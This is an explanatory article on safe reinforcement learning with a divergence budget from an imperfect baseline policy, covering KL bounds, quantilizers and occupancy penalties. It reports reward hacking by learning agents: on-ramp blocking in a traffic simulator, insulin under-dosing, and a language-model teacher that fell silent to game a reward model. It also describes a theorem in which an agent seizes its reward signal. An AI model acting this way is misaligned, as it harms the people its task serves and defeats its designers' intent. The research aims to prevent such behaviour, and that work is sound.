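# Learning safely from a suboptimal baseline policy with an adjustable divergence limit

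## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of a baseline policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Learning from scratch is slow, and when the agent controls a vehicle or a robot arm, some of its errors do damage. Engineers therefore often give the agent existing behaviour to learn from, such as recordings of a human or an old controller. This baseline may be poor or unsafe. One response is to set a numerical limit on how far the agent's behaviour may diverge from the baseline, and to adjust that limit during training.

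A racing game shows the difficulty. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) asked a human player to drive a simulated car and stay in the lane, then trained a neural network on twenty minutes of recorded play. To encourage a smooth ride, the car that was to learn from this network could use the brake at most five times, a rule the player had not been told about.

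### The constrained problem

In the racing game, the state is the 96-by-96-pixel colour image on the screen, and an action is one of twelve combinations of steering, gas and brake. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The car earns about 3.6 points for every new tile of track it reaches and loses one point per time step, so driving slowly lowers its score.

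To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted reward,

J_R(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything random (the track, the policy's own choices), and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value in the racing task, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

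Safety enters as a second signal, the cost C, which in the race counts uses of the brake. Its expected total is J_C(π), built in the same way as J_R(π). The agent's task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h_C,

where h_C is the cost limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A policy that stays within the limit is feasible, and the framework assumes that at least one such policy exists. Because reward and cost stay separate, no amount of speed can pay for a sixth use of the brake.

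J_C is an expectation, so the limit applies to the average number of brake uses per race. With a limit of five, a policy that never brakes in half of its races and brakes ten times in the other half is feasible. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this as a purely statistical guarantee, which leaves individual violations possible. Such a guarantee is too weak for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where the limit has to hold at every step because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware.

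Because the limit applies to an average, the best feasible policy may have to be random. Suppose the car can drive fast and brake eight times, or drive slowly and brake twice. Always driving fast exceeds the limit of five, and always driving slowly leaves some of it unused. Tossing a coin at the start line to choose between them gives an average of exactly five.

The limit h_C can also be set on the wrong scale. According to *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), the limit in many safe-learning tasks is a plain total per episode (one complete run of the task), although the theory uses a discounted sum. Five uses of the brake, at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, add up to only 0.57 after discounting at 0.99 per step, so a limit of five on the discounted sum would hardly restrict the car. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues discounted the reward but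 not the cost.

### Baselines and their faults

Besides human demonstrations, Yang and colleagues list teacher agents, policies from earlier tasks, physics-based controllers, and hand-written rules as sources of baselines. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) takes its baselines from simulators or from data logged before learning began.

A baseline's simplest fault is low reward. The human driver's policy earned a discounted reward of only about 5 in the race, where trained agents later passed 40. Excess cost is a separate fault, since a baseline may be fast but brake too often, or slow but hardly brake at all. Yang and colleagues deliberately built baselines of both sorts, and some with cost close to the limit, to avoid assuming that the baseline was feasible. Wendl and colleagues do assume it is feasible, and their safety guarantee depends on that assumption.

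Poor coverage is harder to see, since it does not show up in the baseline's average reward or cost. A player who stays in the lane produces few recordings of the car outside it, so a policy fitted to those recordings has little data to guide it once the car is on the grass. The policy can also miss rare actions in states that the demonstrator did visit. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies behavioural cloning, the standard method of copying a demonstrator. In its simplest form, this method gives each action in a state a probability equal to the share of the time that the demonstrator chose it there in the data. If the demonstrator uses an action one time in ten, and the state appears ten times in the recordings, the chance that the action never appears is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and in that case the copy gives it probability zero.

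### Why use a baseline, and why copying it is not enough

Even a flawed baseline policy can save time and computing power. It can also make learning safer because, as Wendl and colleagues point out, an agent with no prior knowledge can learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. They add that a prior policy can guide exploration towards promising regions. In the racing experiment, SPACE, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues built to learn from imperfect baselines, reached a reward of 40 with a third of the cost violations of its best rival, a related method that enforced the same cost limit but ignored the human driver. This result comes from one task, averaged over five runs, but the baseline helped even though it was poor.

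The obvious way to use a baseline policy is to copy it. This can work well if the demonstrator obeys the rules. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains an agent to imitate an expert who respects the constraints, without showing the agent the costs. But a faithful copy of the racing driver would also reproduce the driver's braking faults, because nothing in the recording marks them as faults. The copy also generally can't be expected to drive better than the driver, because it has no reward signal to learn from.

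A less naive plan is to start from the copy and fine-tune it, that is, continue training it by reinforcement learning. The agent now receives a reward signal, but it learns only from actions it tries. A copied policy often has low entropy, so it picks nearly the same action every time. If it steers wide at a certain bend with probability 0.001, it will see the result about once in a thousand visits, and if the probability is zero, it never will. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct small problems and prove that, unless there are enough demonstrations, half of all draws of the data give a copy from which no amount of further trial leads to a near-optimal policy. The proof shows that this failure is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. Their remedy is to make the copy more random wherever demonstrations are sparse.

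Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the problem occurs in some tasks but not all. They trained an agent towards the baseline until it earned the same reward as the baseline, then trained it on the task reward. On three tasks with simulated bodies, the agent kept within the cost limit but seldom improved its reward after the switch. They attributed this lack of improvement to low entropy. In the car race, the agent eventually matched SPACE's reward, but more slowly and with more constraint violations.

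### Measuring distance from the baseline

A middle course is to let the agent depart from the baseline, but only so far. This needs a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions. The result is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

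Suppose that before a certain bend the driver brakes half the time and coasts half the time, while the learner has come to brake only one time in ten. With the learner first,

KL(learner ‖ driver) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

With the driver first,

KL(driver ‖ learner) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

The gap between the two widens as the learner gives up braking:

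| Learner's probability of braking (driver's is 0.5) | KL(learner ‖ driver) | KL(driver ‖ learner) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.001 | 0.685 | 2.761 |
| 0 | 0.693 | infinite |

With the driver first, the divergence penalizes the learner for dropping anything the driver does, and the penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability of that action goes to zero. Researchers call this order mode-covering because it forces the learner to spread its probability over all the driver's habits. The order with the learner first is mode-seeking, since the learner may settle on one of the driver's habits and abandon the rest. In the table, such a collapse still gives a divergence of 0.693 nats, because the learner has to move the abandoned action's probability elsewhere. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes this kind of collapse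 as free of penalty, which is true only of the abandoned action's own term in the sum, which is zero.

The learner-first order puts an infinite penalty on actions the baseline never takes. If the driver never brakes at some bend, KL(learner ‖ driver) is infinite as soon as the learner brakes there at all. This order therefore suits a learner that has to drop a bad habit, such as needless braking, but obstructs one that needs an action missing from the baseline. Poor coverage in the baseline then makes the limit itself faulty, as well as the starting point.

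Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so readers need to check the order of the distributions in each one. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls the divergence "forward" when the fixed reference comes first and "reverse" when the learner does. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward" for penalties with the learner first.

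A policy covers many states, so the divergence at each state has to be combined into one number. Yang and colleagues treat it just like a cost. With D(s) = KL(π(s) ‖ π_B(s)) as the divergence from the baseline π_B at state s, they require

J_D(π) = E[ D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + γ²D(s₂) + … ] ≤ h_D.

h_D is the divergence budget. This sum includes only the states that the learner visits, so disagreement with the baseline policy in other states doesn't use any of the budget.

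In the car race, the budget started at 5 nats, without discounting, over runs of 1,000 steps. Spread evenly, that is 0.005 nats per step, the difference between braking 50% of the time and braking 45% of the time (first row of the table). The learner could instead match the driver at almost every step and cut its probability of braking from 50% to 10% at about thirteen steps.

### Trust region and divergence budget

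Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also use a trust region, a KL limit that is easy to confuse with the budget. It restricts how far a single update may move the policy from its previous version. This is meant to keep learning stable, because the agent estimates the effect of a change from data that the old policy collected, and the estimate is good only for small changes. The trust region moves with the policy after each update, whereas the region around the baseline stays in place and can only grow or shrink.

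A trust region alone therefore does not keep an agent near its baseline. In the car race, each of the 600 updates could move the policy by at most 0.0005 nats, averaged over states. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a policy that started at the baseline and always moved in the same direction would be about 0.008 nats per state away after four updates of the maximum size, which exceeds the initial budget of 0.005 nats per step.

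The order of the arguments matters much less for a trust region, because the two orders give almost the same divergence when the distributions are nearly equal, as the first row of the table shows. Yang and colleagues write the trust region with the new policy first, while He and colleagues put the old policy first.

An algorithm that uses both limits confines each new policy to the overlap of two regions. In work on language models, He et al. argue that this overlap becomes increasingly restrictive as the current policy moves away from its starting point, and may exclude good policies that a stable update could otherwise reach. Their argument concerns a fixed rule for staying near the baseline, and is one reason to make the budget adjustable.

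### Safety at the end and safety during training

Calling an agent safe can mean that its final policy satisfies J_C(π) ≤ h_C, or that every policy it used during training did. Wendl and colleagues formally state the stronger requirement that each of the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_N, which the agent runs in successive episodes, must keep its expected cost within the limit. This definition tolerates low reward during learning as long as the agent stays within that limit.

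An agent can violate constraints far more often during training than after it, because violations tend to come early. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts violations over the whole of training and finds that they become much rarer in the later stages. Testing only the finished policy would miss most of them. These early violations may not matter in a simulator, but they do on a real road. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still breaks the cost limit while it learns, even though the algorithm corrects towards the limit at every update.

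Some papers, including *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), use "safe" in another sense, to mean that a policy performs at least as well as the baseline. By that standard, a car that laps faster than the baseline human driver is safe, no matter how often it brakes.

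## What a divergence limit does and does not guarantee

A designer who sets a divergence limit usually wants to know how much more cost than the baseline the learner could incur while staying within it. A short derivation gives an upper bound, which is high for realistic limits.

### From divergence to cost

The derivation needs the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the expected extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline from s onward. If the baseline almost never brakes on a certain straight, braking there has a cost advantage of about 1, as long as it doesn't change how much braking comes later.

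Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002 that these advantages account for the whole difference in cost between two policies. Their performance difference lemma is an exact identity:

J_C(π) − J_C(π_B) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The average runs over the states that the learner π visits, with later visits counting for less, and over the actions it chooses there.

In each state, the advantages average to zero over the baseline's actions. The learner's average advantage in state s is therefore at most max|A_C| times the sum of |π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| over the actions. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(D(s)/2), where D(s) is the KL divergence at s. So the learner's average advantage in state s is at most max|A_C| · √(2D(s)).

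It remains to average over states. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average of D(s) over the learner's states is (1 − γ)J_D(π), which the budget keeps below (1 − γ)h_D. Putting this into the identity gives

|J_C(π) − J_C(π_B)| ≤ max|A_C| · √( 2h_D / (1 − γ) ).

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) chains the same two inequalities to bound the change between successive policies.

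With a divergence budget of 5 nats, γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the bound on the increase in cost is √1000, or about 31.6, which is too loose to be useful when the cost limit is 5. Guaranteeing that the cost rises by no more than 1 would require a budget of 0.005 nats. In the car race, where neither cost nor divergence was discounted, the equivalent bound over T steps is max|A_C| · √(2Th_D). For 1,000 steps, 5 nats and a largest advantage of 1, that is 100 uses of the brake.

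A tighter derivation would not help much. Suppose the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 at every step, so that no advantage exceeds 0.5 and the bound on the increase in discounted cost is 15.8. A budget of 5 nats, spread evenly, allows 0.05 nats per step, which is enough to raise the probability of braking to 0.657. The discounted cost then rises from 50 to 65.7, very close to the maximum the bound permits. The bound is looser for a more careful baseline, but the cost can still rise a lot. If the baseline brakes with probability 0.05, its discounted cost is 5, and a learner with the same budget can raise it to about 13.

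The assumption that no advantage exceeds 1 is also generous. If one wrong turn can make the car incur a unit of cost at every later step, the advantage of that turn approaches 100, and the bound exceeds any cost the car could incur. The bound also limits how far the cost can fall, so a small budget can stop the learner from making a baseline safe when it breaks the cost limit.

### The bounds behind TRPO and CPO

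Similar bounds exist for trust regions, where the comparison is with the learner's own previous version. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, introduced the method that SPACE uses for its reward step. Its theory guarantees that

J_R(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max KL(π_old ‖ π_new),

where L is an estimate of the new policy's reward from data that the old policy collected, and the maximum is over all states. The constant, as *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) gives it, is C = 4γ max|A_R| / (1 − γ)², where A_R is the advantage for reward. For γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600. An update that moves the policy by just 0.0005 nats in its worst state could then fall short of the estimate by almost 20. In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and limits the KL divergence directly, which allows larger steps.

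*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, extends the approach to problems with a cost limit and uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. In the version Yang and colleagues use in their proofs, the cost can exceed its estimate by up to √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.0005, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum excess is 313. A small update normally has a much smaller ε, but the bound is still weak.

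Putting the same average divergence of 0.0005 nats into the baseline bound gives only 3.2. The hundredfold difference arises because the two bounds measure divergence in different states. The TRPO and CPO bounds use the states that the old policy visited, because the data come from there, so they must account for the new policy drifting into other states. The baseline budget already measures divergence in the states the learner visits, so it doesn't need that correction.

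Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) point out in *Cautious Policy Programming* that many bounds of this family also contain a worst case over all states and actions, which is hard to compute, and that algorithms relying on them have mostly been confined to small problems. *Constrained Policy Optimization* nonetheless reports that trust-region steps usually improve the policy. These bounds are better treated as a reason to keep updates small than as a prediction of an update's effect.

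Pinsker's inequality holds for either order of the KL divergence because total variation is symmetric, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for language models. But the order matters a great deal for rare events.

### Rare disasters

To see what a budget does about rare disasters, which an average cost can hide, consider whole episodes. The probability of a trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions, is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same for learner and baseline, so it cancels when one divides one by the other:

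ln( P_π(τ) / P_B(τ) ) = Σ ln( π(a_t|s_t) / π_B(a_t|s_t) ).

Averaging the right-hand side over the learner's trajectories gives the expected sum of the divergences D(s₀) + D(s₁) + … . Without discounting, a budget on the summed divergence is therefore a budget on the KL divergence between two distributions over entire episodes.

Now sort the trajectories into those that contain a certain disaster and those that don't. Let p be the probability of the disaster under the baseline and q its probability under the learner. Lumping outcomes together never increases a KL divergence, so

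q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ h_D.

If p is one in a million and the divergence limit is 1 nat, the learner can raise the risk to about 9.5%. At q = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000) = 1.089 and the second is 0.905 × ln(0.905) = −0.090, which add up to 0.999. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the risk can still reach about 0.16%, since 0.00157 × ln(1,570) − 0.00157 ≈ 0.00998.

| Budget (nats) | Highest possible risk | Multiple of the baseline's risk |
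|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 5 | 41% | 410,000 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

A learner can reach these figures if the disaster depends on a single action. Suppose the baseline crosses the centre line at one particular bend with probability one in a million. A learner that crosses it there with probability 9.5%, and otherwise copies the baseline perfectly, diverges from the baseline by 1 nat. The limit gives the learner no incentive to do this, but a reward for cutting corners would.

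The protection is so weak because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the baseline's risk of disaster shrinks. A much safer baseline therefore barely helps. If its risk is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a learner allowed 1 nat of divergence can still reach a 4.3% risk. A cost limit could prevent this, but only if the designers counted the disaster as a cost and the training data contain enough cases to estimate it.

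The reverse order, KL(baseline ‖ learner), gives an even weaker guarantee. With a limit of 1 nat, the learner can have up to a 63% chance of doing something the baseline never does, whereas a limit on KL(learner ‖ baseline) rules this out.

### Capping the probability ratio

Capping the probability ratio itself gives more direct protection. If no trajectory can be more than M times as likely under the learner as under the baseline, then no event can be either, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline has at most an M-in-a-million chance under the learner. If costs are never negative, the learner's expected cost is also at most M times the baseline's.

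Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) works this way. In its simplest form, it draws many plans from the baseline, ranks them by reward, and picks one at random from the best tenth. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline, so M = 10. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the quantilizer as closely related to KL limits.

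A cap of M also limits the KL divergence to ln M, which is 2.3 nats for M = 10, but a KL limit of ln M does not guarantee a cap of M. A learner with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could raise the one-in-a-million risk to about 20%, whereas the tenfold cap keeps it to at most one in a hundred thousand.

A divergence limit also restricts how much the policy can improve on the baseline. A quantilizer with M = 10 can on average do no better than the best tenth of what the baseline does, which for the human driver in the car race may not be very good. The cap also has to cover the whole episode. If it applied only to single actions, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps could compound to about 21,000. And since the guarantee is relative to the baseline, a tenfold cap would still allow crashes up to half the time if the baseline crashes one time in twenty.

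### Occupancies and χ² divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose something between the two. They compare occupancies, where a policy's occupancy μ gives the share of its discounted time that it spends in each combination of state and action. They measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_B) = Σ (μ_π − μ_B)² / μ_B.

Because the χ² divergence divides by μ_B, it heavily penalizes time spent in states the baseline rarely visits. If the baseline spends a millionth of its time in some dangerous state and the learner spends 9.5% there, the χ² divergence is at least 9,000, while the KL divergence between the occupancies may be only 1 nat. A χ² limit of 1 would hold the learner's time in that state to about 0.1%, which is far stricter than a KL limit of 1 nat but still a thousand times the baseline's share.

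Laidlaw and colleagues developed the idea because designers often can't write down what they really want an agent to do. Designers instead reward a proxy, such as average traffic speed in place of short commutes. A proxy that is sensible for ordinary behaviour may fail once an agent optimises it. In the researchers' traffic simulator, the agent learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The researchers define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the baseline.

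Their main theorem assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation r over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the baseline, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

For r = 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 0.25, the term to subtract is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Any policy whose proxy reward rises by more than 0.3 standard deviations must therefore have a higher true reward. Safety here means only doing no worse than the baseline. The theorem also requires the learner to avoid every state-action pair that the baseline never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists within those bounds, but the right-hand side is never positive, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement.

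They also prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can give such a guarantee. In a variant of their construction, a car leaves the road with probability 1% per step under the baseline and 2% under the learner, and can't get back. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time off the road rises from 50% to 66%, although the divergence averages only 0.0013 nats per step. Making both probabilities ten times smaller and the horizon ten times longer leaves the shares about the same and cuts the average divergence to a tenth.

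This objection is weaker against the budget J_D, which sums divergences instead of averaging them. In the example, the sum is about 0.13 nats and stays near that value however long the horizon is. The summed divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are equal for language models, where each sequence of words leads to its own state.

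They trained agents on a proxy with various penalties for diverging from the baseline, then measured the true reward. Besides traffic, the tasks were setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The table shows the median of five runs at the best penalty strength (higher is better; traffic and insulin are in thousands).

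| Task | Baseline | No penalty | Actions, KL | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Performance collapsed without a penalty. Every penalty prevented this, though the action penalty still led to a slight loss on the insulin task. Most of the gain on that task came from penalizing divergence in occupancies instead of actions, and using χ² instead of KL added little. The proxy reward for that task favored saving money on insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less at each step could look close to the baseline in its actions while the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. On a fifth task, training a language model on a reward learned from human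 preferences, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

The table makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward, which a designer in this situation doesn't know. The χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths. However, they are harder to compute, because the algorithm has to train a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the baseline's and use its output to estimate the ratio of the occupancies. The theorem applies to the exact divergence, but the algorithm uses an estimate, which is likely to be least accurate in the rarely visited states where accuracy matters most.

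### When the baseline is a copy of a trusted policy

So far the baseline's own behaviour has been the standard. Often, though, the policy people trust is a human demonstrator's, and the baseline is a model trained to imitate that person. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy that stays close to that model may not behave as safely as the demonstrator.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Training an imitator makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound on it that tightens with more demonstrations. The divergence limit applies to KL(learner ‖ imitator). Even if both are tiny, KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) can be infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never crosses the centre line, but the imitator, trained on limited data, crosses with a probability of one in a million. If the learner crosses with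 the same probability, both divergences can be close to zero, but KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) is infinite because the demonstrator never crosses. By the earlier calculation, a learner with a limit of 1 nat could cross 9.5% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem goes further, under strong assumptions. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The learner maximises a reward that a short program can compute. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

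The proof uses an event that has never happened before, such as a new kind of road condition. For every explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, a second explanation makes the same predictions until the event occurs and predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on, so past data fit both equally well. If the second explanation's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour at least that much probability, and switching to it adds at most 0.69Δ nats in total to the learner's divergence from the imitator. The learner can imitate faithfully until the event occurs, which leaves the whole divergence limit available for the switch.

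A longer episode or a safer demonstrator does not increase the required divergence. More training data increases it extremely slowly, because the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex only gradually.

One objection is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but reply that it formalises very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose imitators are becoming more careful and open-minded. Another weakness is the size of Δ, because the extra instructions have to describe the reward, the event and a search for good policies, which would probably take hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language. The resulting bound is far above a budget of 10 or 20 nats, so the theorem alone does not show that budgets of that size fail.

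In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art, play a student in a written conversation. The learner played the teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Its baseline was the same model. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the learner's total divergence from the baseline.

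With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also replied with silence, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages used up much of the teacher's divergence limit, but after them the baseline also gave silence a high probability, so further silence added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed to stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

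When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence budget the same, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. The behaviour was no closer to the baseline, even though the divergence per token had halved. They advise practitioners to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The learner may also have moved far from real human teachers, but this is less certain because nobody can measure that divergence directly. Cohen and colleagues argue that it did, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and surely fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this. That threshold is right for behaviour the learner shows almost every time, but for behaviour it shows half the time, a divergence of 10 nats is compatible with a human frequency as low as one in two billion.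 The 10-nat teachers fell silent only part of the time, so the argument is weaker than it looks. Cohen and colleagues also used only seven training runs and discarded one because it earned too little reward. The experiment does show that a learner can make a lasting change to its behaviour within a modest divergence limit, which fits with other findings on over-optimised reward models.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps all the explanations of the demonstrator that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, which holds with high probability for a suitable setting, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the demonstrator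 will take an action. Any learner within a given KL limit of this imitator is then also within that limit of the demonstrator. The method requires a person to be available to answer, although requests become rarer over time. It is also intractable in its exact form, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it because they had no practical approximation.

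## Penalties, constraints and projections that keep a policy near its baseline

The training algorithm has to enforce whatever divergence limit the designer chooses. It can subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward, adjust the weight of that penalty until the policy meets the limit, or update the policy to increase reward and then move it back within the limit. These methods can all lead to the same policy in simple problems, but they go wrong in different ways with neural networks and noisy data.

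### A penalty with a fixed weight

The simplest approach is to maximise

J_R(π) − λ J_D(π),

where the weight λ is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs the learner. This is called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. It needs no special machinery, because the algorithm can treat the penalty as part of the reward at each step.

For a single decision, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the baseline's probability of each action by e^(R/λ), where R is the action's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the baseline brakes half the time at a bend and coasts the other half, and coasting earns one point more. With λ = 1, the learner coasts with probability 0.73, a divergence of 0.11 nats from the baseline. Multiplying all the rewards by ten while keeping λ = 1 raises the probability of coasting above 0.9999 and the divergence to 0.69 nats.

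The penalty weight sets how much each nat of divergence lowers the learner's objective, but it doesn't fix how far the policy moves from its baseline. A designer who wants to limit divergence to 5 nats has to find the right weight by trial and error, and that weight may change as the learner discovers better ways to earn reward.

### Overconfident baselines

A penalty also requires the baseline's probabilities to be sensible in every state the learner visits. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues found that these probabilities can be badly wrong when the baseline is a neural network fitted to demonstrations.

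Rudner and colleagues study tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The baseline in such tasks is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, over actions, and a network outputs its mean μ_B and variance σ_B² for each state. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible, which constrains its output only in states that occur in the demonstrations. Elsewhere the variance ought to be large, since the network has no data there. When they plotted the variance for a simulated robot hand opening a door, it was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

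If learner and baseline have the same variance, their divergence in a state is

KL(learner ‖ baseline) = (μ − μ_B)² / (2σ_B²).

A gap of 0.3 between the mean actions gives a divergence of 4.5 nats when the variance is 0.01, which is almost all of SPACE's initial divergence limit in the car race. When the variance is 0.001, the same gap gives 45 nats. The gradient of the penalty, which determines the update, also grows in proportion to 1/σ_B², and Rudner and colleagues prove that it goes to infinity as the variance goes to zero. The penalty therefore pulls the learner hardest towards the baseline's action in states where that action is little more than a guess.

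To check that low variance causes the harm, they took a baseline whose mean actions earned 60% of the optimal reward and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Lower variance made the penalty and the gradients larger, and the agent's reward grew more slowly or collapsed. Values below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse in variance, and neither did adding a training term that favours randomness. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still steadily pushes the learner towards bad actions. The fitted networks in the experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01.

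Replacing the network with a Gaussian process did work. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between a new state and the recorded ones, so its variance grows with distance from the data. For the door task, Rudner and colleagues gave every baseline the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time by themselves, and changed only the variance. The trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks, but almost every time with those from the Gaussian process. This is strong evidence that the variance caused the failures, although it comes from six runs on one task.

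The Gaussian process also worked as well with one demonstration as with fifteen on a simulated running task. However, it is slower, and the slowdown grows with the amount of data. With 15,000 data points, a training epoch on the running task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

These tasks had competent demonstrators and no cost limit. The remedy has a drawback for safety applications. A baseline with a wide variance permits almost any action, so the learner has the most freedom in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it encourages exploration, but a real robot would need some other protection in those states.

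### A limit with a learned multiplier

Instead of choosing the weight by hand, a designer can let the algorithm learn it. After each update, the algorithm sets

λ ← max( 0, λ + β( J_D(π) − h_D ) ),

where β is a learning rate. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is within it. The designer now chooses the amount of divergence in nats, and the algorithm finds the price. The weight is then a Lagrange multiplier, and the same rule works for a cost limit if J_C and h_C replace J_D and h_D.

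The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 5 nats, β is 0.1, and the divergence after successive updates is 8, 7, 6 and 5. The multiplier rises by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and is highest just as the policy reaches the limit. It keeps pushing the divergence down until enough updates below the limit have reduced the multiplier.

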